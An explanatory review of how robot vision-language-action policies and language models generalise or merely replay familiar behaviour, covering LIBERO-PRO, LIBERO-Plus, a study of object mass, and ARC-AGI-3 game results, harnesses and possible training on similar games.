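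The trained agents also fell short of the theorem's guarantee when distinguishing levels were very rare. An adversary that only replays levels can't store a distinguishing level until it comes across one, and the weaker methods failed when this happened too rarely. When there were none at all, ACCEL could still produce the intended behaviour, but only if its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

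## Robot policies built on vision-language models: adjusting or replaying

A robot that takes instructions in words can have the same problem as the CoinRun agent. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the policy can do the task perfectly by recognising the scene and ignoring the words.

Developers make a vision-language-action model (VLA) by training a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text, on recordings of people operating robots. The VLA converts camera images, an instruction and often the position of the robot's arm into internal vectors, from which it computes motor commands in one of two ways. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce commands one token at a time, as a language model produces text. OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a command into 256 bins and has a token for each bin. Other VLAs, such as π0, π0.5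 and SmolVLA, have a second network called an action expert, which starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a series of commands, using the vision-language model's activations as input.

Researchers often compare VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a carton of milk in a basket or a bowl on a stove. Each command is seven numbers that move the hand, rotate it, and open or close the gripper. Many VLAs succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for a person to notice.

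### When the old motion is wrong

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed seven aspects of the tasks one at a time, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Starting the arm in a different pose cut the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, from 97.1% to 37.2%, and that of π0 from 94.2% to 6.6%. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rates of ten policies by an average of 25 percentage points, a smaller drop than most of the other changes caused.

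The policies might have understood the new wording or simply made little use of instructions. To find out, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on the tasks that involve different objects, and fell substantially only on the longest tasks.

The researchers then asked for a different object in a familiar scene. The training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup, and the new instruction was to pick up the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the attempts they examined, the robot went for the original object.

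OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 26.8% when the wording of the instructions changed, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that VLAs tend to ignore instructions completely. The policies also depend on camera images rather than blindly replaying a recorded motion, since success fell to nearly zero when the researchers blacked out all the images.

Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they altered a task in which the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. They swapped the bottle for a can of soup, removed it, or replaced the instruction with random letters. Each time, the arm made almost the same movement, even when there was nothing to grasp. When they moved the target object, the arm tended to reach for its old position. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 once it had moved more than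 about 0.4.

Neither team counted how often the robot repeated the original motion across all attempts, but the success rates fit this explanation well. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, averaged the LIBERO-PRO results for π0.5, which succeeds in 96.9% of ordinary LIBERO attempts. It succeeded in 95.8% of attempts when the instruction was reworded and 96.0% when the objects looked different. Its success rate fell to 20.8% when two objects swapped places, and to 0.75% when the instruction gave a different task in the same scene.

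The motion from training was still correct in the first two tests, but the robot had to move differently in the other two. Projecting each new scene onto the closest training scene would produce roughly this pattern. However, the 20.8% result shows that π0.5 could sometimes direct the robot to an object's new position.

### Robustness and adjustment

A policy can succeed in a new situation by moving differently, which is adjustment, or by repeating a motion that still works, which is robustness. Either may be good enough for the robot's owner, but robustness ends when the old motion stops working.

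A success rate can tell adjusting from replaying only if the old motion would fail in the new situation. Swapping two objects usually makes it fail, but making an object heavier may not, because a strong arm can lift a full carton with the same commands as an empty one. In that case researchers have to examine the commands.

In *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, Xu (2026) used object mass to examine first whether VLAs contain information about an object's physical properties, and then whether they use that information when they lift something.

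### Reading an object's mass from the activations

The first part covered seven VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST, π0.5, SmolVLA, VLA-JEPA and GR00T-N1.7. Xu took 200 objects from one collection of robot recordings and 88 from another, and used the language model GPT-4.1 to label them for twelve properties. Five were physical: mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size. The others were material, typical sound, price, category, usual location, colour and whether the object is disposable. For properties that come in degrees, GPT-4.1 compared objects in pairs, and Xu turned its answers into a ranking.

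Xu gave each VLA an image from a recording and an instruction to pick up the object, then trained linear probes on the VLA's activations. The mass probes predicted which of two objects was heavier and were tested on objects left out of their training. Using the activations for the object's name, they were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

On average, the probes could read all twelve properties better than chance, but the physical properties were among the hardest. Probes that compared objects by sound or price were about 80% accurate. Part of this gap may come from the labels. GPT-4.1's labels matched reference data in 96% of comparisons for sound but only about 84% for mass, and label errors lower a probe's measured accuracy.

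Probes for mass were 8 percentage points less accurate on the object's name in the VLAs than in the vision-language models they were built from, but 8 points more accurate on the camera image, so robot training did not simply erase information about mass.

Xu also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which measures whether a property organises the activations as a whole. For every pair of objects, RSA calculates the distance between their activations and the difference in the property. The RSA score is the rank correlation between these distances and differences, so it is high if, for example, objects with similar masses have similar activations.

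A property can be easy for a probe to read and still have an RSA score of zero. Suppose that a network represents each object with two numbers:

| Object | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Light food | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy food | 0 | 1 |
| Light tool | 10 | 0 |
| Heavy tool | 10 | 1 |

A probe can read mass perfectly from the second number. But the light food is much closer to the heavy food than to the light tool, because the first number dominates the distances. With straight-line distances, the RSA score is 0.87 for category and exactly 0 for mass. (Xu measured distance by the angle between activation vectors, but the principle is the same.)

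Probes could decode fragility from every set of activations that Xu tested, yet its RSA scores for the images and the commands were zero or slightly negative. Properties such as price, material and usual location had the highest scores. Further training on LIBERO did not make the physical properties more prominent overall.

### Lifting a full carton

The second part of the study tested how the policies behave with a heavier object. LIBERO gives every object a density of 100 kg/m³, a tenth that of water, so a carton of milk weighs 31.7 g, about as much as an empty carton. Each object's weight therefore never varied in LIBERO training.

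Xu made containers as heavy as if they were full, which multiplied their weight by 8 to 25. Six of the VLAs (all but GR00T-N1.7) attempted 23 tasks, 20 times in each condition. In 13 tasks the container was closed, so only the instruction could signal the change. The conditions for the milk carton were as follows:

| Condition | Name in the instruction | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "the milk" | 31.7 g |
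| Rephrased | "the carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Empty | "the empty carton of milk" | 31.7 g |
| Full | "the full carton of milk" | 308.9 g |

In the other ten tasks, which used mugs and a bowl, the instruction stayed the same, and the image showed coffee or soup in the container.

With closed containers, all six policies did worse in the full condition than in the original one. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and OpenVLA's from 0.81 to 0.49. But no policy did more than 0.08 worse with a full container than with an "empty" one. SmolVLA's rate with "empty" containers was therefore at most 0.20, so the wording alone caused at least 0.51 of its 0.59 drop. Without the rephrased and empty conditions, these policies would have seemed unable to handle the weight. For π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, no change in wording or weight lowered the success rate by more than 0.05.

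When the image showed the contents, π0-FAST fell from 0.93 to 0.74 and π0.5 from 0.90 to 0.77. Xu did not test visible coffee with the original weight, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the weight and how much from the unfamiliar picture.

### Measuring whether the lift changed

People lift heavier objects later and more slowly. To look for a similar change, Xu compared the first ten commands from the moment the gripper closed. Xu measured the distance between two attempts as the root mean square difference between their commands. If the hand rises by 10 mm at every step in one attempt and by 14 mm in another, their vertical commands are 4 mm apart.

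Even under identical conditions, a VLA gives somewhat different commands from one attempt to the next, so Xu divided the distance between conditions by the distance within them:

R = d(original, changed) / ½[d(original, original) + d(changed, changed)].

Each d is an average over pairs of attempts. Suppose two attempts at lifting the original carton differ by 4 mm on average, and so do two attempts at lifting the full one. If an attempt with the original carton and one with the full carton also differ by 4 mm on average, R = 1, and changing the carton made no more difference than repeating the task. If they differ by 6 mm, R = 1.5.

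The table compares each changed condition with the original. It gives R for the vertical commands, averaged over tasks.

| Policy | Rephrased | Empty | Full, according to the instruction | Full, according to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| π0.5 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| π0-FAST | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| SmolVLA | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| VLA-JEPA | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
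| OpenVLA | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Most values are close to 1. The success of π0.5 with full closed containers therefore looks like robustness, since its commands hardly changed.

SmolVLA, the most instructive exception, slowed its lift in response to unfamiliar wording. It lifted the container 9.2 mm per step more slowly when the instruction called it full, much as a person might, but also 9.3 mm per step more slowly when the instruction called it empty, and 6.9 mm per step more slowly when the instruction only rephrased its name.

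π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA changed their lifts only when the contents were visible. They commanded a faster lift in all ten tasks, by 7.3 and 2.7 mm per step. Xu calls this the opposite of what people do. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the human studies measured how fast the object rose, while Xu measured the commands. A load makes the arm lag behind its commands, so a larger command could be a sensible way to compensate.

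These two policies may also have computed some of the ten commands after the arm had begun to carry the load, so they could have been correcting for the lag. But then they should also have corrected for it with the heavy closed containers, where their values of R were 1.03 and 1.01. The picture of the contents is therefore the more likely cause.

### What the ten commands leave out

π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA plan 50 commands at a time. For these three, Xu used only attempts in which all ten commands belonged to the plan that was already under way when the gripper closed. The policy had computed them before it could observe the effect of the load. This was a deliberate choice, because Xu wanted to know whether a policy anticipates weight from a word or an image. It means that R says little about whether the policy corrects its movement once the arm carries the load. The walking robots that estimated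 their load from half a second of movement would also have failed a test of anticipation, because they had no camera and no instruction.

R can also miss small changes. If random variation makes two attempts differ by 4 mm, and a full carton shifts every command by 1 mm, the distance between conditions rises only to about √(4² + 1²) = 4.1 mm, assuming the shift is unrelated to the random variation, so R is 1.03. The values near 1 rule out a large consistent change in the lift, but they don't support Xu's claim that these policies never adapt to the cue.

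### Why a policy might not use what a probe can read

In the example with foods and tools, an action expert that reads only the first number would treat heavy and light tools alike, although the second number contains the mass. Xu trained the probe to find the mass, but the action expert is trained to find it only if using it improves its commands.

Xu suggests that demonstrations rarely provide such a reason. They mainly record whether a person completed the task, and a person operating a robot may lift most objects in about the same way. An action expert that copies one standard lift then matches the recordings well. LIBERO provides even less reason because each object always has the same weight.

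The probes do not show whether the policies lacked information about the added weight or had it and did not use it. They compared different objects, such as a mug and an apple, and a network can do well on that comparison from the names alone. Xu did not test whether the activations distinguish a full carton from an empty one. Xu also probed VLAs that had not yet been trained on LIBERO, because its 13 objects were too few for reliable probing.

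To help decide, researchers could push the activations in the direction that the probe associates with greater mass and see whether the lift changes, much as Akkaya and colleagues erased their robot hand's memory. If the lift stayed the same, the policy would not be using mass in the form that the probe detects. If the lift changed, the policy could use the information, and the problem would be that neither the word "full" nor the picture of coffee produces it.

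### Where the higher scores come from

Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus than those in the original study, where the highest overall score was 69.6%, excluding a policy that Fei and colleagues trained specially. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists 85.7% for π0.5 and 82.2% for Cosmos Policy, which is based on a video generator. It also reports 87.8% for the policy it introduces, but that policy's results for the seven changes average only about 83% when weighted by the number of tasks. Scores for the same model can also vary between evaluations. π0 scored 53.6% in one and 69.4% in another.

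Broader training data clearly explains some gains. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional recordings with new cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and extra objects. They made these recordings by repeating the commands from the original demonstrations in the altered scenes and keeping the attempts that succeeded. They did not move the target objects or change the arm's starting pose.

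| What changed in the test | OpenVLA-OFT | After the additional training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% | 75.4% |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% | 77.5% |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | 96.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Objects added or moved | 68.7% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| All tests | 67.9% | 79.5% | 85.7% |

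The largest gain was for camera position, where the new training views differed from the test views by only 5°. With a new starting pose, the policy still failed in about 70% of attempts. The additional recordings made the policy more robust, but they contained no new motions, so it could mainly learn from them to recognise when an old motion applied.

Changing what a policy learns to predict can also improve its performance. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) made only this change to several policies, keeping their data and architecture fixed. During training, each policy had to predict features of a future camera image from the current one, as well as the right commands. For one policy, this task replaced generating a future image, and its score on a sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks rose from 65.3% to 79.95%. Adding the task to another policy, which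 had learned only commands, raised its score from 77.0% to 81.1%. None of these policies had trained on a large collection of robot recordings beforehand.

It is less clear whether this made the policies better at adjusting. The policy that rose to 79.95% improved most with new cameras, image noise and new wording, but got slightly worse with new starting poses, from 54.8% to 49.2%. A third policy hardly improved with new cameras, but rose from 50.3% to 68.0% with new starting poses and from 67.3% to 81.4% when objects were added or moved. An arm that starts elsewhere has to move differently at first, so these gains are better evidence of adjustment, although the arm may only need to return to a familiar path.

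A high overall score on LIBERO-Plus is weak evidence that a policy adjusts to new situations, because the motion it learned in training is still correct under most of the benchmark's changes. π0.5 scores 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus but only 0.75% when it has to do a different task in a familiar scene.

### Policies that reason before each move

Tang and colleagues trained a different kind of policy that does much better when the task changes. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that takes images and text and reasons in words before answering. In each round, the model receives camera images and the arm's position, reasons about what to do, and outputs the hand's next movement. Ordinary control software then carries out that movement. Earlier rounds stay in the model's context.

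The model was trained with reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations, and was rewarded only for completing the task. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Tang and colleagues did not train, reached 80.6% with the same set-up at its maximum reasoning setting.

The next table compares the trained Qwen model with π0.5 on LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO.

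| Test | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects look different | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Objects swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Different task in the same scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |

The reasoning model performs worse than π0.5 wherever the old motion still works, but far better where it does not. Repeating the old motion would usually fail in the last two tests, so the reasoning model's successes there are good evidence that it adjusts its movements to the instruction and the scene.

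More varied robot data can't easily explain this advantage. At that stage the model's only robot training was on LIBERO, while π0.5 had been trained on many other robot recordings before the LIBERO demonstrations. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about a task, rather than imitating demonstrations, makes the difference. Their comparison doesn't isolate either factor, because the two policies also differ in their underlying models, training methods and forms of command. With less reasoning time, the reasoning model's success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%, so it depends heavily on reasoning. But Tang and colleagues didn't report this comparison for the changed tasks.

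The advantage does not extend to every change that requires a different movement. On LIBERO-Plus, a new starting pose lowered the reasoning model's score by 36.5 percentage points and π0.5's by only 19.4.

The reasoning model was trained further on two tasks in another simulator, then tested on those tasks with a real two-armed robot it had never used in training. It succeeded in 18 of 30 attempts. The version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in seven and the original Qwen model in none, so some of what the model learned from LIBERO carried over to a new robot and new tasks.

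These results don't show that the model can adjust to a property that never varied in training. A different task in a familiar scene mostly recombines objects and words that the model was trained on. None of the changes in LIBERO-PRO alters an object's weight.

Xu's measure would need some changes before it could test the reasoning model on weight. The model chooses where the hand should go and the control software sets its speed, so the model can slow a lift only by choosing smaller moves. It could still respond to weight in other ways, such as taking a firmer grip after a mug slips, because the earlier rounds stay in its context. A fair test would give it several mugs that look alike, some of them heavy, and let it drop one. Testing each mug with a small lift and changing its grip only on the heavy ones would show that it was adjusting to weight, while handling every mug more cautiously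 would show only that it was reacting to the drop.

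## Language models in games they have never seen

A robot doing a different task in a familiar scene still deals with the same kinds of objects and forces as in training. A game with invented rules is a harder test because the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 such games for testing AI systems. At first, the best language model scored 0.50%. By September, the top model scored 99.9%, although it had more help remembering earlier turns. Some of the early failures are unusually clear cases of projection, because the models named the familiar games they were drawing on. It is harder to tell whether the later successes are adaptation.

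### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt doesn't include the rules or what counts as winning.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, describes how the designers tried to make the games unfamiliar by avoiding words, numbers, recognisable pictures and similarities to existing games. They also checked whether one program could solve two of the games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. If so, the two games were probably too alike. This check compared the games only with each other, so the designers relied on their own judgement to keep them different from published games.

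The games rely on some basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical, and things fall and bounce. Language models' training data certainly includes these ideas, so a model might win by combining them, without learning a kind of rule that was absent from its training.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that random moves sometimes win, about once in 355 attempts in the game ls20. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so the player has to carry over what it learned and correct it when a new level contradicts it.

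If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above the human standard. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. If a model completes only the first two levels of a six-level game, matching the baseline on the first and taking twice as many actions on the second, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/21, or 7.1%, for the game.

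The count starts when the player first encounters the game, so it includes exploration. A model that tries everything will score badly even if it eventually wins. The human baseline comes from members of the public who had never seen the game. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private, for testing models hosted on their developers' servers, and the last 55 are reserved for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics from the public ones.

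### Mistaking one game for another

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of public games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The replays show each action alongside the model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works out what to do.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These scores are so low that the difference between them means little. In a six-level game, completing the tutorial level as efficiently as the human baseline earns 1/21 of the game's score, or 0.087% of the total across 55 games. GPT-5.5's score is equivalent to completing about five such tutorial levels, and Opus 4.7's to about two.

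In their traces, the models repeatedly explained unfamiliar mechanics as those of known games, including Tetris, Pong, Sokoban (in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares) and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. In another game, cd82, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to copy a pattern. GPT-5.5 treated this game as a simulation of falling sand or as Flood-It, a game about spreading colours.

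A person might also think of Tetris, and the analogy could suggest something useful to try. But according to ARC Prize, the models turned a visual resemblance into a theory of the whole game, then wasted actions on things that mattered only if the theory was true. This is projection, and the language models seem to have matched by appearance, like the video models that kept a ball's colour and changed its speed. Small transformers similarly retrieved functions from their training that did not fit the examples.

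The two models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory early and act on it confidently, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but had trouble choosing one. In ar25, a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without committing to reflection.

A more common failure was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to point the bucket the right way and then dip it. In cn04, it correctly discovered at step 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it, but it kept trying to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was wrongly treating changes in the top row of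 the screen as progress.

### Winning a level with the wrong theory

The clearest example of misleading success is ka59, a game with two characters and two target outlines. Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions but interpreted a click as teleporting the active character. A click probably switches control to the other character, since ARC Prize credits GPT-5.5 with recognising that the player could switch between them.

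If so, the model could keep the wrong theory even after winning a level. Suppose the second character stands near the second target. The model clicks there and presses a few keys, and a character moves onto the target. Under the wrong theory, the first character jumped across the screen, although the second character was actually there all along. Both explanations lead to the same actions, so the model wins the level either way.

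| Level of ka59 | Opus 4.7's theory | What the game required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A click teleports the active character | A short sequence of moves that also worked under the wrong theory | Won in 37 actions |
| 2 | Clicking each target fills it | Matching shapes and pushing | Not completed |

The second level exposed the error in Opus 4.7's teleporting theory, just as pushing the cart at 20 N exposed the error in a mass estimate that had fit well at 10 N. The cart controller could refit the mass after one bad prediction, but Opus 4.7 replaced its theory with another false one about clicking and never recovered.

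One click on an empty cell in the first level might have exposed the mistake. The active character should move there if clicks teleport it, and stay where it is if clicks only switch characters. But a player who is already winning has little reason to test this, and it gets the same reward for winning the level under either theory, much as a CoinRun agent was rewarded for running to the right because the coin was at the end of the level. Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% for the game because the first level counts for little in the score.

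ARC Prize gives ar25 as a second example, but it is less clear. In the first level, Opus 4.7 correctly recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth step, so its early success did not rest on a false theory. In the second level, the player could also move the mirror's axis. Opus 4.7 discovered this at step 227 but did not hold on to the discovery and use it. Instead, it began to follow rules that the game did not have, about punching holes and needing a flip.

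The next version, Opus 4.8, did only slightly better. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 1.5% in June and credits the model with finding mechanics faster than Opus 4.7. Its example is that Opus 4.8 derived the reflection rule in ar25 by the fifth frame, but Opus 4.7 had derived it at the fourth step. Opus 4.8 still committed to a wrong sub-goal after succeeding on early levels.

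### How far to trust the traces

ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game. Two AI coding assistants, Codex and Claude Code, then compared the models' traces with these strategies and looked for patterns across games. A person checked the findings. The examples show that these failures happen, but ARC Prize doesn't report how often each one occurred or how often the person disagreed with the assistants.

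The standard test did not return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so ARC Prize ran the model again in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game more explicitly. This mode may well have prompted more interpretations, which could partly explain why GPT-5.5's traces run through one known game after another and why it appeared to differ from Opus 4.7.

A model's stated reasoning may also not be what determines its actions. The ka59 example is fairly convincing evidence that the reasoning did guide the actions, because the model wrote that clicking a target would fill it, and it clicked the targets. To tell whether the Breakout analogy guided GPT-5.5's play, one would need to check whether it made moves that make sense only in Breakout. A stronger test would be to delete the analogy from the model's notes partway through a game and see whether its next moves changed.

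### What the models could remember

Later models did far better on the semi-private games:

| Model | Month in 2026 | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| Opus 4.8 | June | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

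A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each new frame, carries out the action the model chooses, and determines which notes and earlier turns the model can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

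OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

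A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters can hold no more than 42 frames. If the same limit applied to Opus 4.7, by the time it discovered the movable axis in ar25 at step 227, it could see nothing from before about step 185 except what it had copied into later notes. Some apparent failures to learn from earlier levels may therefore have happened because the model could no longer see those levels.

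GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was preserved and compaction was switched on, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, ran the test itself. But the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so neither better training nor familiarity with similar games can explain the increase.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair to Opus 5, whose score comes from the harder semi-private games. The article also quotes ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, who accepts general settings available to every customer but rejects harnesses made for the benchmark.

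ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. ARC Prize ran them at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, but Astra did better with none than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, whereas at low effort it would think privately and lose the result. ARC Prize did not test this explanation, but it would fit the other evidence that memory matters.

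Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%, so memory cannot explain the whole rise. Astra may have been better at using the notes it was allowed to keep. It developed a compact notation for each game, writing one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes matched each control to its position on the screen. Such notes are short, but a model can write them only after working out which objects and actions matter. More memory lets a model accumulate evidence for the rules of a new game, as the half-second history did for the walking robot, but the model still has to infer those rules.

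### Training on similar games

A model could also have improved because its developer trained it on games like these. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but its developer can still train it on thousands of imitations. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something similar may have happened, perhaps unintentionally, with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles made of coloured grids. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours although the prompt had not mentioned the benchmark or its colour code, so its training had evidently included material about those puzzles.

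Outsiders have examined this possibility most closely in Claude Opus 5. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributes this to better logical reasoning. The article also notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

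Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. If the model had become generally better at unfamiliar games, it should have improved on both Witness and ARC-AGI-3. It did improve on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3, where it scored about twenty times as high as Opus 4.8. Its Witness score of 43.4 was statistically tied with those of two other models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. But on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%.

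In one of Ning's games, which used common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have recognised the kind of game from the opening frame. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on similar games.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad result could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its far lower overall score. He also doubted that a game with common mechanics tests novelty at all. Both points are fair, and two games are too few to draw a conclusion from. The smaller improvement across Witness as a whole is better evidence that some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to games of that type, though a difference in scoring between the two benchmarks could also explain it.

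A model trained on many similar games may still adapt to new ones, as transformers trained on enough different regression tasks did with new regression tasks. Such a model would have learned how to explore a game, which is more useful than a collection of solutions but may work only for games similar to those it was trained on.

### Revising a theory within a game

The best numerical evidence that Astra learned the rules is its efficiency. ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A model that won by blind search, or that carried a false theory from one level into the next as Opus 4.7 did in ka59, would use too many actions to be this efficient.

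The human baseline is not especially demanding, though. Participants received $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took, so they had little reason to use fewer. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored only 48% on the public games. But the models did not know how their actions would affect their scores either.

A model can also be efficient either because it learns a rule quickly or because it already knows it. If Astra recognised a type of game from the first frame, as Opus 5 apparently did on Witness, it would need very few actions to explore. To tell which was the case, one would have to look at what happened when its first idea was wrong.

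ARC Prize describes one game, tu93, in which Astra expanded its model of the rules as it played. In this run, the PRO-LONG harness let Astra write and run its own code. Astra began with a program for finding its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols. Another of its programs compared predictions with what happened in the game. Such a comparison would have shown that the teleporting theory in ka59 was false. However, ARC Prize chose the example from many runs, and doesn't report how often Astra started with a false theory or how long it took to abandon one.

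*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, a harness with this kind of checking built in. A model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against the record of its earlier moves, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the official harness. A combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored about 99% with Schema. The models' weights had not changed, so they must already have been able to work out most of these games, given the right procedure.

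Schema also gives the model a lasting record and a way to run code, so the gain may not come only from testing theories. The scores are somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, and ARC Prize has not verified them. All the games were public, so the results don't show how well Schema would work on games its designers could not have seen.

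An earlier experiment shows that the same strategy can be nearly perfect in one game and useless in another, but it is weaker evidence that familiarity with the game made the difference. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, but in bp35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the result as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and the paper draws the same lesson. The result in tr87 does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to play.

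Astra's 99.9% is harder to dismiss in this way, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games and the semi-private games differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize notes that all the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

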